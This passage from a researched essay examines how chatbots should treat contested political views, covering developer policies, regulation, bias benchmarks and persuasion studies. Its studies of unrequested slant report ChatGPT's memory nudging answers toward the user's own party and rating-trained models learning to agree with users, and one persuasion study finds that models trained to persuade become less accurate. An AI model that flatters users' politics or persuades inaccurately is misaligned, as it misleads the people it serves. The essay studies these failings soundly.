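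OpenAI also gives an example of a user who insists that the model pick a side in a debate. The model says it is flipping an imaginary coin, which lands on yes. This is a lottery, like random dictatorship, but it gives both sides even odds whatever their support. Because the model tells the user about the coin flip, nobody should mistake the answer for advice.

Voting advice combines facts with the user's own values. In a 2026 report on voters who consult chatbots, *The Philadelphia Inquirer* describes Mia Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat in Los Angeles County. She faced dozens of local contests, so she photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined. When she then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and help with strategic voting options, it directed her to voter guides. Her second request included the values that the first had left out.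 A chatbot could have asked for them so that she didn't have to reword her request.

When users ask for speeches, an AI should be fair across users, not within each speech. A supporter and an opponent of the inheritance tax should get speeches of equal quality. OpenAI wants its models to argue for almost any point of view on request, and its examples include a case for limiting city buildings to three storeys and a case for Stalin as a good leader. The case for Stalin includes a reminder that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths.

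A speech written for one person to give also differs from a campaign that sends messages to a million people, because the speech's audience knows who is speaking, while people who receive mass-produced messages may not know that one organisation is behind all of them. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) bans campaign messaging at scale but allows campaigns to use OpenAI's products for "human-directed work" such as planning and everyday writing. A candidate's speech is probably allowed under that policy. But Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, points out that OpenAI's formal usage policy banned any use for political campaigning, which would rule the speech out.

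Anthropic's texts differ on this too. The company has trained models on a list of character traits since early 2024, and one of the traits published in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is a refusal to write rhetoric that people could use in political ads. But the tests in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) count creating campaign content among the legitimate requests that Claude should fulfil.

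Distributional pluralism is plainly the right aim for only one kind of request, a simulated survey. Someone testing a questionnaire needs answers that vary as real people's do, so balanced essays would not help. Current models are unreliable at this, so the chatbot should label the results as simulated and point to a real poll if there is one.

### What OpenAI has written

The October 2025 Model Spec has a section on taking an objective point of view. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, OpenAI generally wants the model to describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But the model should clearly say that fundamental violations of human rights, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong.

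That is the neutral standard, but the section also contains a proportional rule. When a topic has several perspectives, the model should give the strongest arguments for each and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

The rule doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. It follows an instruction to describe significant views, especially those backed by reliable sources, so it may mean something close to Wikipedia's due weight. If it means acceptance among the public, taxing heirs gets 6 percent of the answer, hardly enough to make the strongest argument for it. Acceptance can also conflict with evidence, since a common belief about who pays the tax may have no evidence behind it, and the rule gives no method for combining the two.

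OpenAI's own example doesn't follow the rule very closely. The model answer to "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" has 54 words on the case for higher taxes and 64 on the case against, followed by a sentence on the trade-offs. Most Americans tell pollsters they want the rich to pay more. If 60 percent do, a proportional answer of the same length would have about 71 words for and 47 against. The example also leaves out how many people hold each view. It looks much more like the balanced answers in the PARETO study than a proportional one.

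In October 2026 OpenAI replaced this version. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their explicit instructions. The new version is organised around five values, including honesty and human agency (strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The tax example in the older version has a similar weakness, because it has only two sides and neither is unpopular. The current version may word the proportional rule differently, so anyone relying on the rule would need to check.

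### What other developers have written

Anthropic's policy is more consistently neutral and does not depend on how many people hold a view. The company trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour, a principle it attributes to Claude's constitution.

The more detailed list in *Measuring political bias in Claude* combines several ideas. Claude should represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, which resembles Overton pluralism. It should make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks, which is steerable pluralism. It should also pass the "Ideological Turing Test" by describing each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support, which is close to Stray's idea of letting the sides judge.

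An instruction to cover viewpoints in equal depth is clear only when somebody has listed the viewpoints. Anthropic's published method compares answers to requests from two opposing perspectives, and one of the character traits it wants Claude to have is that nobody should be able to identify Claude as conservative or liberal. An answer that treated abolishing the inheritance tax and keeping it with perfect fairness would meet both standards even if it never mentioned taxing heirs.

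The other large developers have written less about how to divide an answer among competing views. In a June 2026 comparison, Bernard found that Google's elections statement didn't discuss political bias. In his quick test, Google's default search still left out AI-written answers on elections, although the Gemini app and the AI Mode in search did respond. Meta's elections statement didn't mention safeguards for its AI models, but when Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it said it wanted the model to articulate both sides of contentious issues. Bernard found no clear elections policy at xAI, and he cites a *San Francisco Standard* report that its chatbot Grok would readily endorse candidates.

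| Developer | What it has asked for | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No stance on moral questions, with attention in proportion to acceptance and evidence | Neutral, with a proportional rule for space |
| Anthropic | Equal depth, engagement and rigour, and no unsolicited opinions | Neutral |
| Meta | Articulating both sides | Neutral, but with little detail |
| Google | Nothing on bias in its elections statement | Unclear |
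| xAI | No clear elections policy | Unclear |

No company in the table has adopted the majoritarian or the deliberative standard.

These texts mostly set defaults that business customers can change. Anthropic says customers who build on Claude through its API can configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who instructs the model to oppose affirmative action. A user who asks that developer's chatbot for its opinion on affirmative action then gets an argument against it, possibly without knowing that anyone chose the slant. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where outside developers must not add biases that would make it harder for users to form informed opinions.

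Anthropic wrote its constitution for the general-access Claude models and acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Someone judging a chatbot therefore needs to know which product it is and who configured it, as well as which company trained the model.

### The US executive order

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directing federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles.

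The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers mustn't intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them.

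In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending and management, issued guidance requiring agencies to put the principles into their contracts for language models. Agencies must also obtain some basic documents from the seller, such as its acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures.

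The order binds agencies and, through their contracts, the companies that sell to them. It doesn't regulate what a chatbot tells the public, but a company that sells to both the government and the public has reason to train one model that satisfies the government. The order is also part of a wider political campaign. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its work on even-handedness as the administration stepped up its attacks on "woke AI".

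The order doesn't specify which questions are factual, which views count as sides of a contested question or how to measure neutrality. An answer on the inheritance tax could comply whether it gave all four views equal space or divided the space by support. Even a chatbot that argued only for abolishing the tax might comply if its developer disclosed the slant clearly enough.

The ban on intentional bias also misses much of the problem, because many leanings seem to arise in training without anyone choosing them. Although the order is about neutrality, its only named example of dogma comes from one side of American politics, which gives companies a reason to worry more about offending the other side. A developer who responded by testing only for left-wing bias would comply with the order without making its model neutral.

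China's rules reach much further than the American order, which limits what the government may buy. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. They require these services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. On questions where the Chinese state has an official position, a developer there isn't free to apply any of the four standards.

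### Letting the user choose the slant

A developer could let each user choose the AI's slant instead of choosing one for everyone. A setting might offer a conservative, liberal or religious perspective, or let users describe their own.

The case for this rests on autonomy. Adults already choose their newspapers, churches and friends, and a user who asks for a progressive reading of a ballot knows what kind of advice to expect. Someone who has settled on their values may need help applying them, as Taylor did with contests she knew little about. A neutral comparison of every candidate would have been long, and much of it would have repeated arguments she had already considered and rejected.

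OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes objectivity as a default that users can override only with an explicit instruction, while tone can adapt to hints. The reasoning is that an explicit instruction ensures the user knows the perspective has changed.

One objection is that the model may flatter the user. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so a model that learns from their ratings can learn to agree. A user who chooses a perspective gets a better-argued version of what they already believe, and may take the better argument as evidence that they were right. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, OpenAI's tests for political bias penalise ChatGPT for a similar fault, amplifying a user's emotional political language.

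Another objection is that users would come to live in separate realities. On the inheritance question, every user would get the view they already hold, compared with about 40 percent of users under sampling and 54 percent under the majoritarian standard. The case for taxing heirs would then reach only the 6 percent who already support it.

A chatbot with a chosen slant could give every user a different set of facts. Defenders can correctly reply that many people already get their news from sources whose slant they chose, but a newspaper can't adapt each sentence to one reader, and people who buy the same paper at least read the same articles.

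The objections are much stronger against a permanent setting than against a single request. A debater who asks for the best case for raising the tax knows that the answer is one-sided. A user who chose "conservative" eight months ago may have forgotten and mistake the answers for ordinary ones. If a developer offers a permanent setting, it should affect the values used to argue for an answer but not the facts. The chatbot should also show that the setting is on and make it easy to see the standard answer.

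### Slant that nobody asked for

A chatbot can also adjust its political answers to a user without being asked. ChatGPT's memory feature draws on earlier conversations, so the model may infer someone's politics from a remark about their church or job. Most auditors miss this because they send questions to a model directly, without any user's history.

Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested it in real accounts just before the 2026 midterms (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants described their politics to the researchers, who didn't pass this on to ChatGPT. They also installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT questions through their own accounts. Political scientists chose the questions, which covered the candidates'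 positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. One was whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race if the user cared most about the cost of living.

The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so with only one answer of each kind, the researchers could have mistaken random variation for an effect of memory. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing whether memory had been on.

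Memory changed the slant of answers: those with and without it differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, to the left for Democrats and to the right for Republicans.

This effect is small, about the same as if one answer in twelve moved by a single point and the rest stayed the same. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise, which a user would be unlikely to notice.

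The study may understate how much ChatGPT personalises its answers. Even with memory off, a model often has access to the user's full name and approximate location, so the answers used for comparison may have been partly personalised. The other limitations could affect the result in either direction. The participants were volunteers who agreed to install an extension, the judges were AI models, and the researchers call their analysis preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. They measured what ChatGPT wrote, not whether it influenced anyone's vote.

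A slant towards the user's party may come from relevance rather than flattery. If someone has often asked about farm prices, an answer that emphasises farm policy is more useful to them, and it may also favour the party that talks more about farms. Readers can't tell from the published figures whether a slant comes from relevance or from a tendency to please.

Either way, the result conflicts with OpenAI's rules. OpenAI requires an explicit instruction to change the political perspective before a model departs from objectivity, and users hadn't given one. The 2025 Model Spec also bars personalisation in ChatGPT from overriding such defaults.

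The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section on context, which explains how memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI published this version two days before the audit began, and its models' training can lag behind the document, so the audit is not a fair test of the new guidance. But the guidance makes it more important to separate different kinds of preference. If a model has a memory that someone likes short answers, that should affect its answer about the inheritance tax, but a memory that they voted Republican should not unless they ask for that.

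The simplest remedy is to answer contested questions without using memory, at least at first. The researcher Sarah Cen suggests something similar in Fortune (2025), after a study of chatbots' election answers. She thinks it could be better to start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation shape the rest than to aim for perfect personalisation immediately. Such a conversation would take a long time for a ballot with dozens of contests. A chatbot could instead ask once which issues matter most to the user, then show how its comparison of the candidates would change with different priorities.

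## Testing the answers and their effect on opinion

The audit of ChatGPT's memory found that a chatbot can depart from its developer's written rules without anyone intending it. A developer therefore has to choose a standard and also test whether the answers meet it, and each standard needs its own test.

| Standard | Test that fits it | What success looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Collect many written answers, or count the words each view gets in one answer, and compare the shares with a survey | The shares match |
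| Majoritarian | Ask the question in many wordings | Every answer gives the leading view |
| Neutral | Ratings of slant, paired requests, or approval by both sides | Neither side does better |
| Deliberative | Compare changes in users' opinions with those in a deliberative poll | Opinions move the same way |

The first two tests are simple, but they need written answers, because Jo's model learned to match surveys on multiple-choice questions without changing what it wrote. They also need many answers. If a sampling chatbot argues for taxing heirs 6 percent of the time, a developer who collects 50 answers has about a 1 in 22 chance of never seeing that view.

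### Counting the views in an answer

None of these tests measures how many views a single answer contains, which is what matters for Overton pluralism. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* introduced OvertonBench to measure this. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. The study used 60 questions, 15 about politics and 45 about everyday values, such as whether piracy is theft.

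Each participant answered three questions in their own words. They then read eight models' answers to each question and rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer represented their perspective. They also voted on statements by other participants, and the researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with similar views. An answer covers a group's view if the group's average rating of it is at least 4.

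For a question x with a set of views W(x), the coverage of a model's answer M(x) is

coverage(M, x) = (1/|W(x)|) Σ 1{y ∈ M(x)}, over all views y in W(x),

where |W(x)| is the number of views, and 1{y ∈ M(x)} is 1 if the answer covers view y and 0 if it doesn't. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. A weighted version counts each view by the share of participants who hold it.

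On gun control, the researchers found six views. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, so it scored 2/6, or 0.33. About 61 percent of participants held one of the two, that gun laws should be stricter to reduce violence, and about 5 percent held the other, a mixed position. Its weighted score was therefore about 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six views.

The unweighted and weighted scores reward different answers. In the invented survey on the inheritance tax, an answer that covers only abolition (A) scores 0.25 unweighted and 0.54 weighted. An answer that covers only raising the tax (C) and taxing heirs (D) scores 0.50 unweighted and 0.16 weighted. A developer who wants to know whether answers include uncommon views should use the unweighted score, because the weighted one favours answering with the majority.

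Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores averaged 0.39 unweighted and 0.48 weighted. Covering only the most common view on every question would give a weighted score of 0.52, and every model except DeepSeek V3 scored below that. This baseline is slightly too high because it assumes that an answer giving the most common view would satisfy everyone who holds it, but people who share a view often disagree about whether an answer represents it.

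The unweighted scores probably make the models look worse than they are. Only about 60 people answered each question, yet the researchers' method divided them into as many as 19 groups. On gay conversion therapy, it found 13 views, but 82 percent of participants held one of just two, and the published figures imply that only one person held each of the other 11. An answer can't reasonably be expected to include all 11.

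Rankings also depend on the topic of the questions. DeepSeek V3 had the best unweighted score on everyday values (0.49) and the worst on politics (0.22), while o4-mini was best on politics (0.36) and second worst on everyday values. The politics score is therefore more useful to a developer who cares about contested political questions, though it is based on only 15 questions.

Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them from a person's written view and some of their other ratings. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points, compared with 0.70 for using the average of the person's other ratings. Gemini therefore did little to improve predictions of individual ratings, but its ranking of the models was close to the human one. By this method, newer models were no better on the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33, and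 Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest score, 0.19.

### Slant as users see it

One way to test neutrality is to ask users to judge it. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes such a test by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed Americans pairs of answers without naming the models and asked about the answers' slant. According to *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations.

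On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models leaned left. Users saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they saw as the most neutral. xAI's models had the second-largest perceived slant to the left, although the company advertises them as unbiased. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, users saw less slant and rated the answers as better.

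Democrats also saw a slant to the left, which makes the result more convincing because partisans often see bias against their own side. But a perception of slant doesn't show that an answer is wrong. Hall acknowledges that an answer can be accurate without seeming neutral, and vice versa. Training a model to remove all perceived slant could therefore produce false balance.

A low slant score also doesn't mean that an answer covers many views. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* found a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality, so models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted. o4-mini had the best coverage on political questions but was the second most slanted model on Westwood and colleagues' leaderboard. One explanation is that bland, centrist answers seem neutral but represent few people's views.

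The correlation is weak evidence for a trade-off, however, because it rests on seven models and 15 questions. If coverage and slant were unrelated, a sample of seven models would still show a correlation at least this strong more than a third of the time. Developers should measure both, but they have no good reason yet to think that improving one must harm the other.

### Paired prompts

Slant can also appear in how much help a model gives each side. Anthropic tests for this by sending a model two requests on the same topic from opposite political perspectives, such as asking it to argue for Democratic healthcare policy in one and Republican healthcare policy in the other. The November 2025 version of the test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of responses for even-handedness, meaning similar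 depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. The grader also found that Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the opposing view most often, in 46 percent of its answers, while Llama 4 did so in 31 percent. Refusals were rare, and Llama 4 had the highest rate at 9 percent.

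Anthropic designed the test and supplied the grader, but this seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Two other companies' models scored highest, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude's judgement of even-handedness on 92 percent of the pairs. A bigger problem is that Claude ran with a system prompt (instructions a model reads before each conversation) telling it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic says such instructions can make an appreciable difference.

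Paired prompts are a good test of speeches and essays, where an AI should be fair across users. But a model that argues equally well for both sides on request can still favour one when asked a direct question that names no side, such as "What should the government do about the inheritance tax?", so paired prompts are a poor test of those answers.

### How much the instructions matter

In October 2025, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that OpenAI's own tests had found 30 percent less political bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models. Eight months later, an outside test seemed to show the opposite for GPT-5's successor. For the Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked six models Westwood and colleagues' 30 questions and checked whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or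 both.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. The share was 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 percent for Arya (which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative), 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 percent for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers.

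But the Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level, and not to give "the essay" a title. Few users ask for anything like that. An independent replication used the same instructions, got similar results, and then removed the restrictions in stages.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8, only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
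| The Post's test | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| None of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9.3% |
| None of the instructions, and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Questions were excluded as fringe unless at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. One excluded question was whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. Most Republicans don't want that, so a model that rejects it isn't taking the Democrats' side. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.5 gave both sides' arguments 81 percent of the time.

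The reference to an essay may also have encouraged models to argue for one side, as essays often do. Further trials suggested this, but the differences were within the margin of error.

The replication doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is neutral. When AI graders looked for any sign of preference instead of checking whether both sides appeared, they found that 73 percent of its answers leaned at least slightly left, compared with 30 percent of Claude's. The Post's test is best understood as a measure of which side a model picks when it has room for only one. That is useful for judging a voice assistant that gives one-sentence replies, but much less useful for judging a chatbot that usually writes several paragraphs.

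### Six models in a Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* used more ordinary requests. It combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and social media posts. Each combination had three versions, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea, for a total of 148,302 requests across six models. OpenAI's model, which looked very one-sided in the Post's test, was the most balanced of the six in this study.

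The models almost always wrote in favor of the side a user named. When a user called a proposal a bad idea, at least 97 percent of each model's texts opposed it on average. When a user called it a good idea, between 83 and 93 percent supported it.

Grok differed most from the others, mainly on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), its texts averaged +1.2 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged almost exactly zero.

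Wording strongly affected the neutral requests as well. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals, even though some have opposing aims. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender, and +0.79 on repealing the law that made it easier to change one's legal gender. The researchers' example of a neutral request, which asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", helps explain this. A user who makes that request has practically told the model which side to argue, so these scores reflect compliance with the request as well as the model's opinion.

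The researchers also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none was significantly closer to one party than to another. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bastiaan Bruinsma, one of the researchers, says that the models often end up towards the middle of Swedish politics.

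Part of this closeness may come from the scoring. Each party's position on a proposal was scored −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0 and be closest to the party that chose −2 or +2 least often. It would be 1 to 2 points from every party, and nearly all the distances in the study are in that range. A developer who wants to know whether a model favours a party would learn more from the issues on which its texts clearly take a side.

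A language model also classified all the texts, and the researchers hadn't finished checking its classifications against human judgement. They collected single replies rather than conversations, and plan to study what happens when a chatbot has access to a user's history.

### What conversations do to opinion

A slanted answer does more harm if it changes people's minds. In the 2024 experiment with 935 registered US voters, ordinary conversations with AI models moved voting intentions towards Joe Biden. This was an early sign that such answers might do so, but developers have since replaced those models.

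Two larger studies followed in 2025. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk to chatbots that had been told to support a particular candidate. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, at about 10 points among voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate.

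Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 models could persuade nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructing it well made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the message to the individual mattered much less. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI is more persuasive than human experts in text conversations.

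In most of these experiments, the model tries to persuade people. For example, in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), models from four companies argued against each participant's own position on the minimum wage or on college tuition for illegal immigrants. The results show what a campaign could do with a model, and perhaps what a majoritarian or sampling chatbot would do, since each of its answers supports one view. They are weaker evidence about a chatbot that sets out several views.

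*DeliberationBench* comes closer to ordinary use, because its six models were not told to persuade people. About 44 percent of the people who discussed policy with a model said it had changed their views. Their ratings of the political proposals moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of that movement is noise, since people seldom give the same rating twice.

People who discussed the policies changed their opinions in ways similar to participants in earlier deliberative polls, but a control group that talked to a model about travel did not. This comparison with deliberative polls is the only test here that fits the deliberative standard. The researchers warn against training a model to score well on this test, because a model could match a poll's results by quite different means, or could give better information than the poll's participants had.

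The six models changed opinions by similar amounts, although participants found some much more compelling and enjoyable than others, so a developer can't judge a model's influence by how much users like it. The spread of opinion widened after the conversations, an apparent difference from deliberative polls, but it didn't widen significantly more than in the control group.

A fair test must also compare the chatbot with what people would otherwise use. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, surveyed 2,499 eligible voters just after the July 2024 UK election. About a third of chatbot users, or 13 percent of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to research current affairs or political issues before the vote.

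The researchers then had 1,147 people look into topics such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by almost the same amount. Both also moved towards progressive views about equally. Because the search group moved too, this shift seems to come from reading about the topics rather than from using a chatbot.

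In a second experiment with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to persuade or flatter users had no detectable effect on their beliefs. This seems to conflict with Hackenburg's results, but the participants in this experiment were checking facts rather than defending an opinion, and Hackenburg's much larger study could detect smaller effects.

Developers can reduce unwanted influence to some extent. In the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning gave some protection to participants who read it before talking to a model that tried to change their minds. Influence can also be welcome. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that chatbot conversations that challenge partisans' expectations can reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans.

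### Hearing what most people think

A chatbot may influence people even if it only reports a poll. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of the participants' answers matched the actors'. But participants had to answer aloud, so some may have gone along only to avoid embarrassment.

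Political polls can have a similar effect in private. In 2014 David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra told Americans that public support for certain policies was high or low, varying the figure at random. People who read a higher figure were more likely to support the policy themselves, apparently because they took other people's opinions as evidence of whether the policy was good. Diana Mutz has suggested another explanation, that people who learn a view is popular try to think of reasons for it and sometimes convince themselves.

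Real elections also provide evidence. Until 2005, some French overseas territories voted after exit polls from the mainland had revealed the likely winner. Rebecca Morton and colleagues compared those elections with later ones, after a reform moved the territories' vote earlier. They found that knowing the exit poll results reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points and made those who did vote more likely to choose the expected winner.

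None of these studies involved chatbots, and people with firm opinions are probably harder to sway. But the studies give developers reason to be careful about where they put percentages in an answer. If an answer about the inheritance tax opens with the fact that 54 percent want to abolish it, users may read the rest as an explanation of why the majority is right. Putting the figures after the arguments, or giving them only when a user asks, should weaken that effect.

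### When a chatbot changes the polls it reports

If answers influence opinion and the developer bases answers on opinion polls, the chatbot will eventually report opinions that it helped to form. Let p be the share of adults who want to abolish the inheritance tax, and q the share of the chatbot's answers that support abolition. Suppose that each year a share c of all adults ask about the tax and adopt whatever view they read. If these people are a fair sample, support a year later is

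p′ = p + c(q − p).

Suppose that a fifth of adults ask each year and a tenth of those adopt the answer, so that c is 0.02. That is probably too high for any single issue, but it makes the pattern easy to see. If nothing else changes opinion, support for abolition starts at 54 percent and changes as follows:

| How the chatbot answers | Share of answers for abolition | Support after ten years |
|---|---|---|
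| With the majority | 100% | 62% |
| By sampling, with accurate shares | Same as current support | 54% |
| By sampling, but always 10 points too high | Current support plus 10 points | 56% |
| With equal space for four views, if each wins over the same number of people | 25% | 49% |

A chatbot that gives the majority's answer increases that majority. After ten years, the developer's new survey seems to confirm the chatbot's answer, even though nobody has offered a new argument or discovered a new fact about the tax.

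If a chatbot recommends the majority's side, a survey error can turn a minority view into the majority view. Suppose 49 percent of people are on one side of a two-sided question, but sampling error makes a survey show 51 percent. The chatbot starts to recommend that side, and over the next year 2 percent of the people on the other side switch. Support is then 49 + 0.02 × 51, or just over 50 percent.

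Sampling with accurate shares avoids the loop, because the chatbot draws as many people to each view as it draws away from it. This is an advantage of the proportional standard, but it depends on good calibration. If the model over-represents abolition by a constant 10 points, each new survey includes the shift in opinion caused by the previous year's error, so the target moves and opinion keeps drifting.

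Equal space also changes opinion, and in this example abolition loses its majority. But the example unrealistically assumes that every case wins over the same number of people. Users who read all four cases can compare them, so the result should depend mostly on which arguments they find convincing. A developer has less reason to object to a change that happens this way.

Chatbots' answers can also feed back into training, because people post them online, where developers collect text to train the next model. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that when models train repeatedly on text from earlier models, the rarest content disappears first. A proposal with 6 percent support, such as taxing heirs, could become less common in the training text with each new model, even if just as many people still support it.

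A developer can look for the first loop by surveying people who use the chatbot and people who don't. If support for abolition rises only among users, the chatbot may be responsible, but users may also differ in other ways, such as age. An experiment would give a clearer answer. The developer could leave the majority's view and the percentages out of the answers for a small random group of users, then survey both groups a few months later. The difference in their support for the majority's view would show how much of that support comes from the chatbot's reports of opinion.
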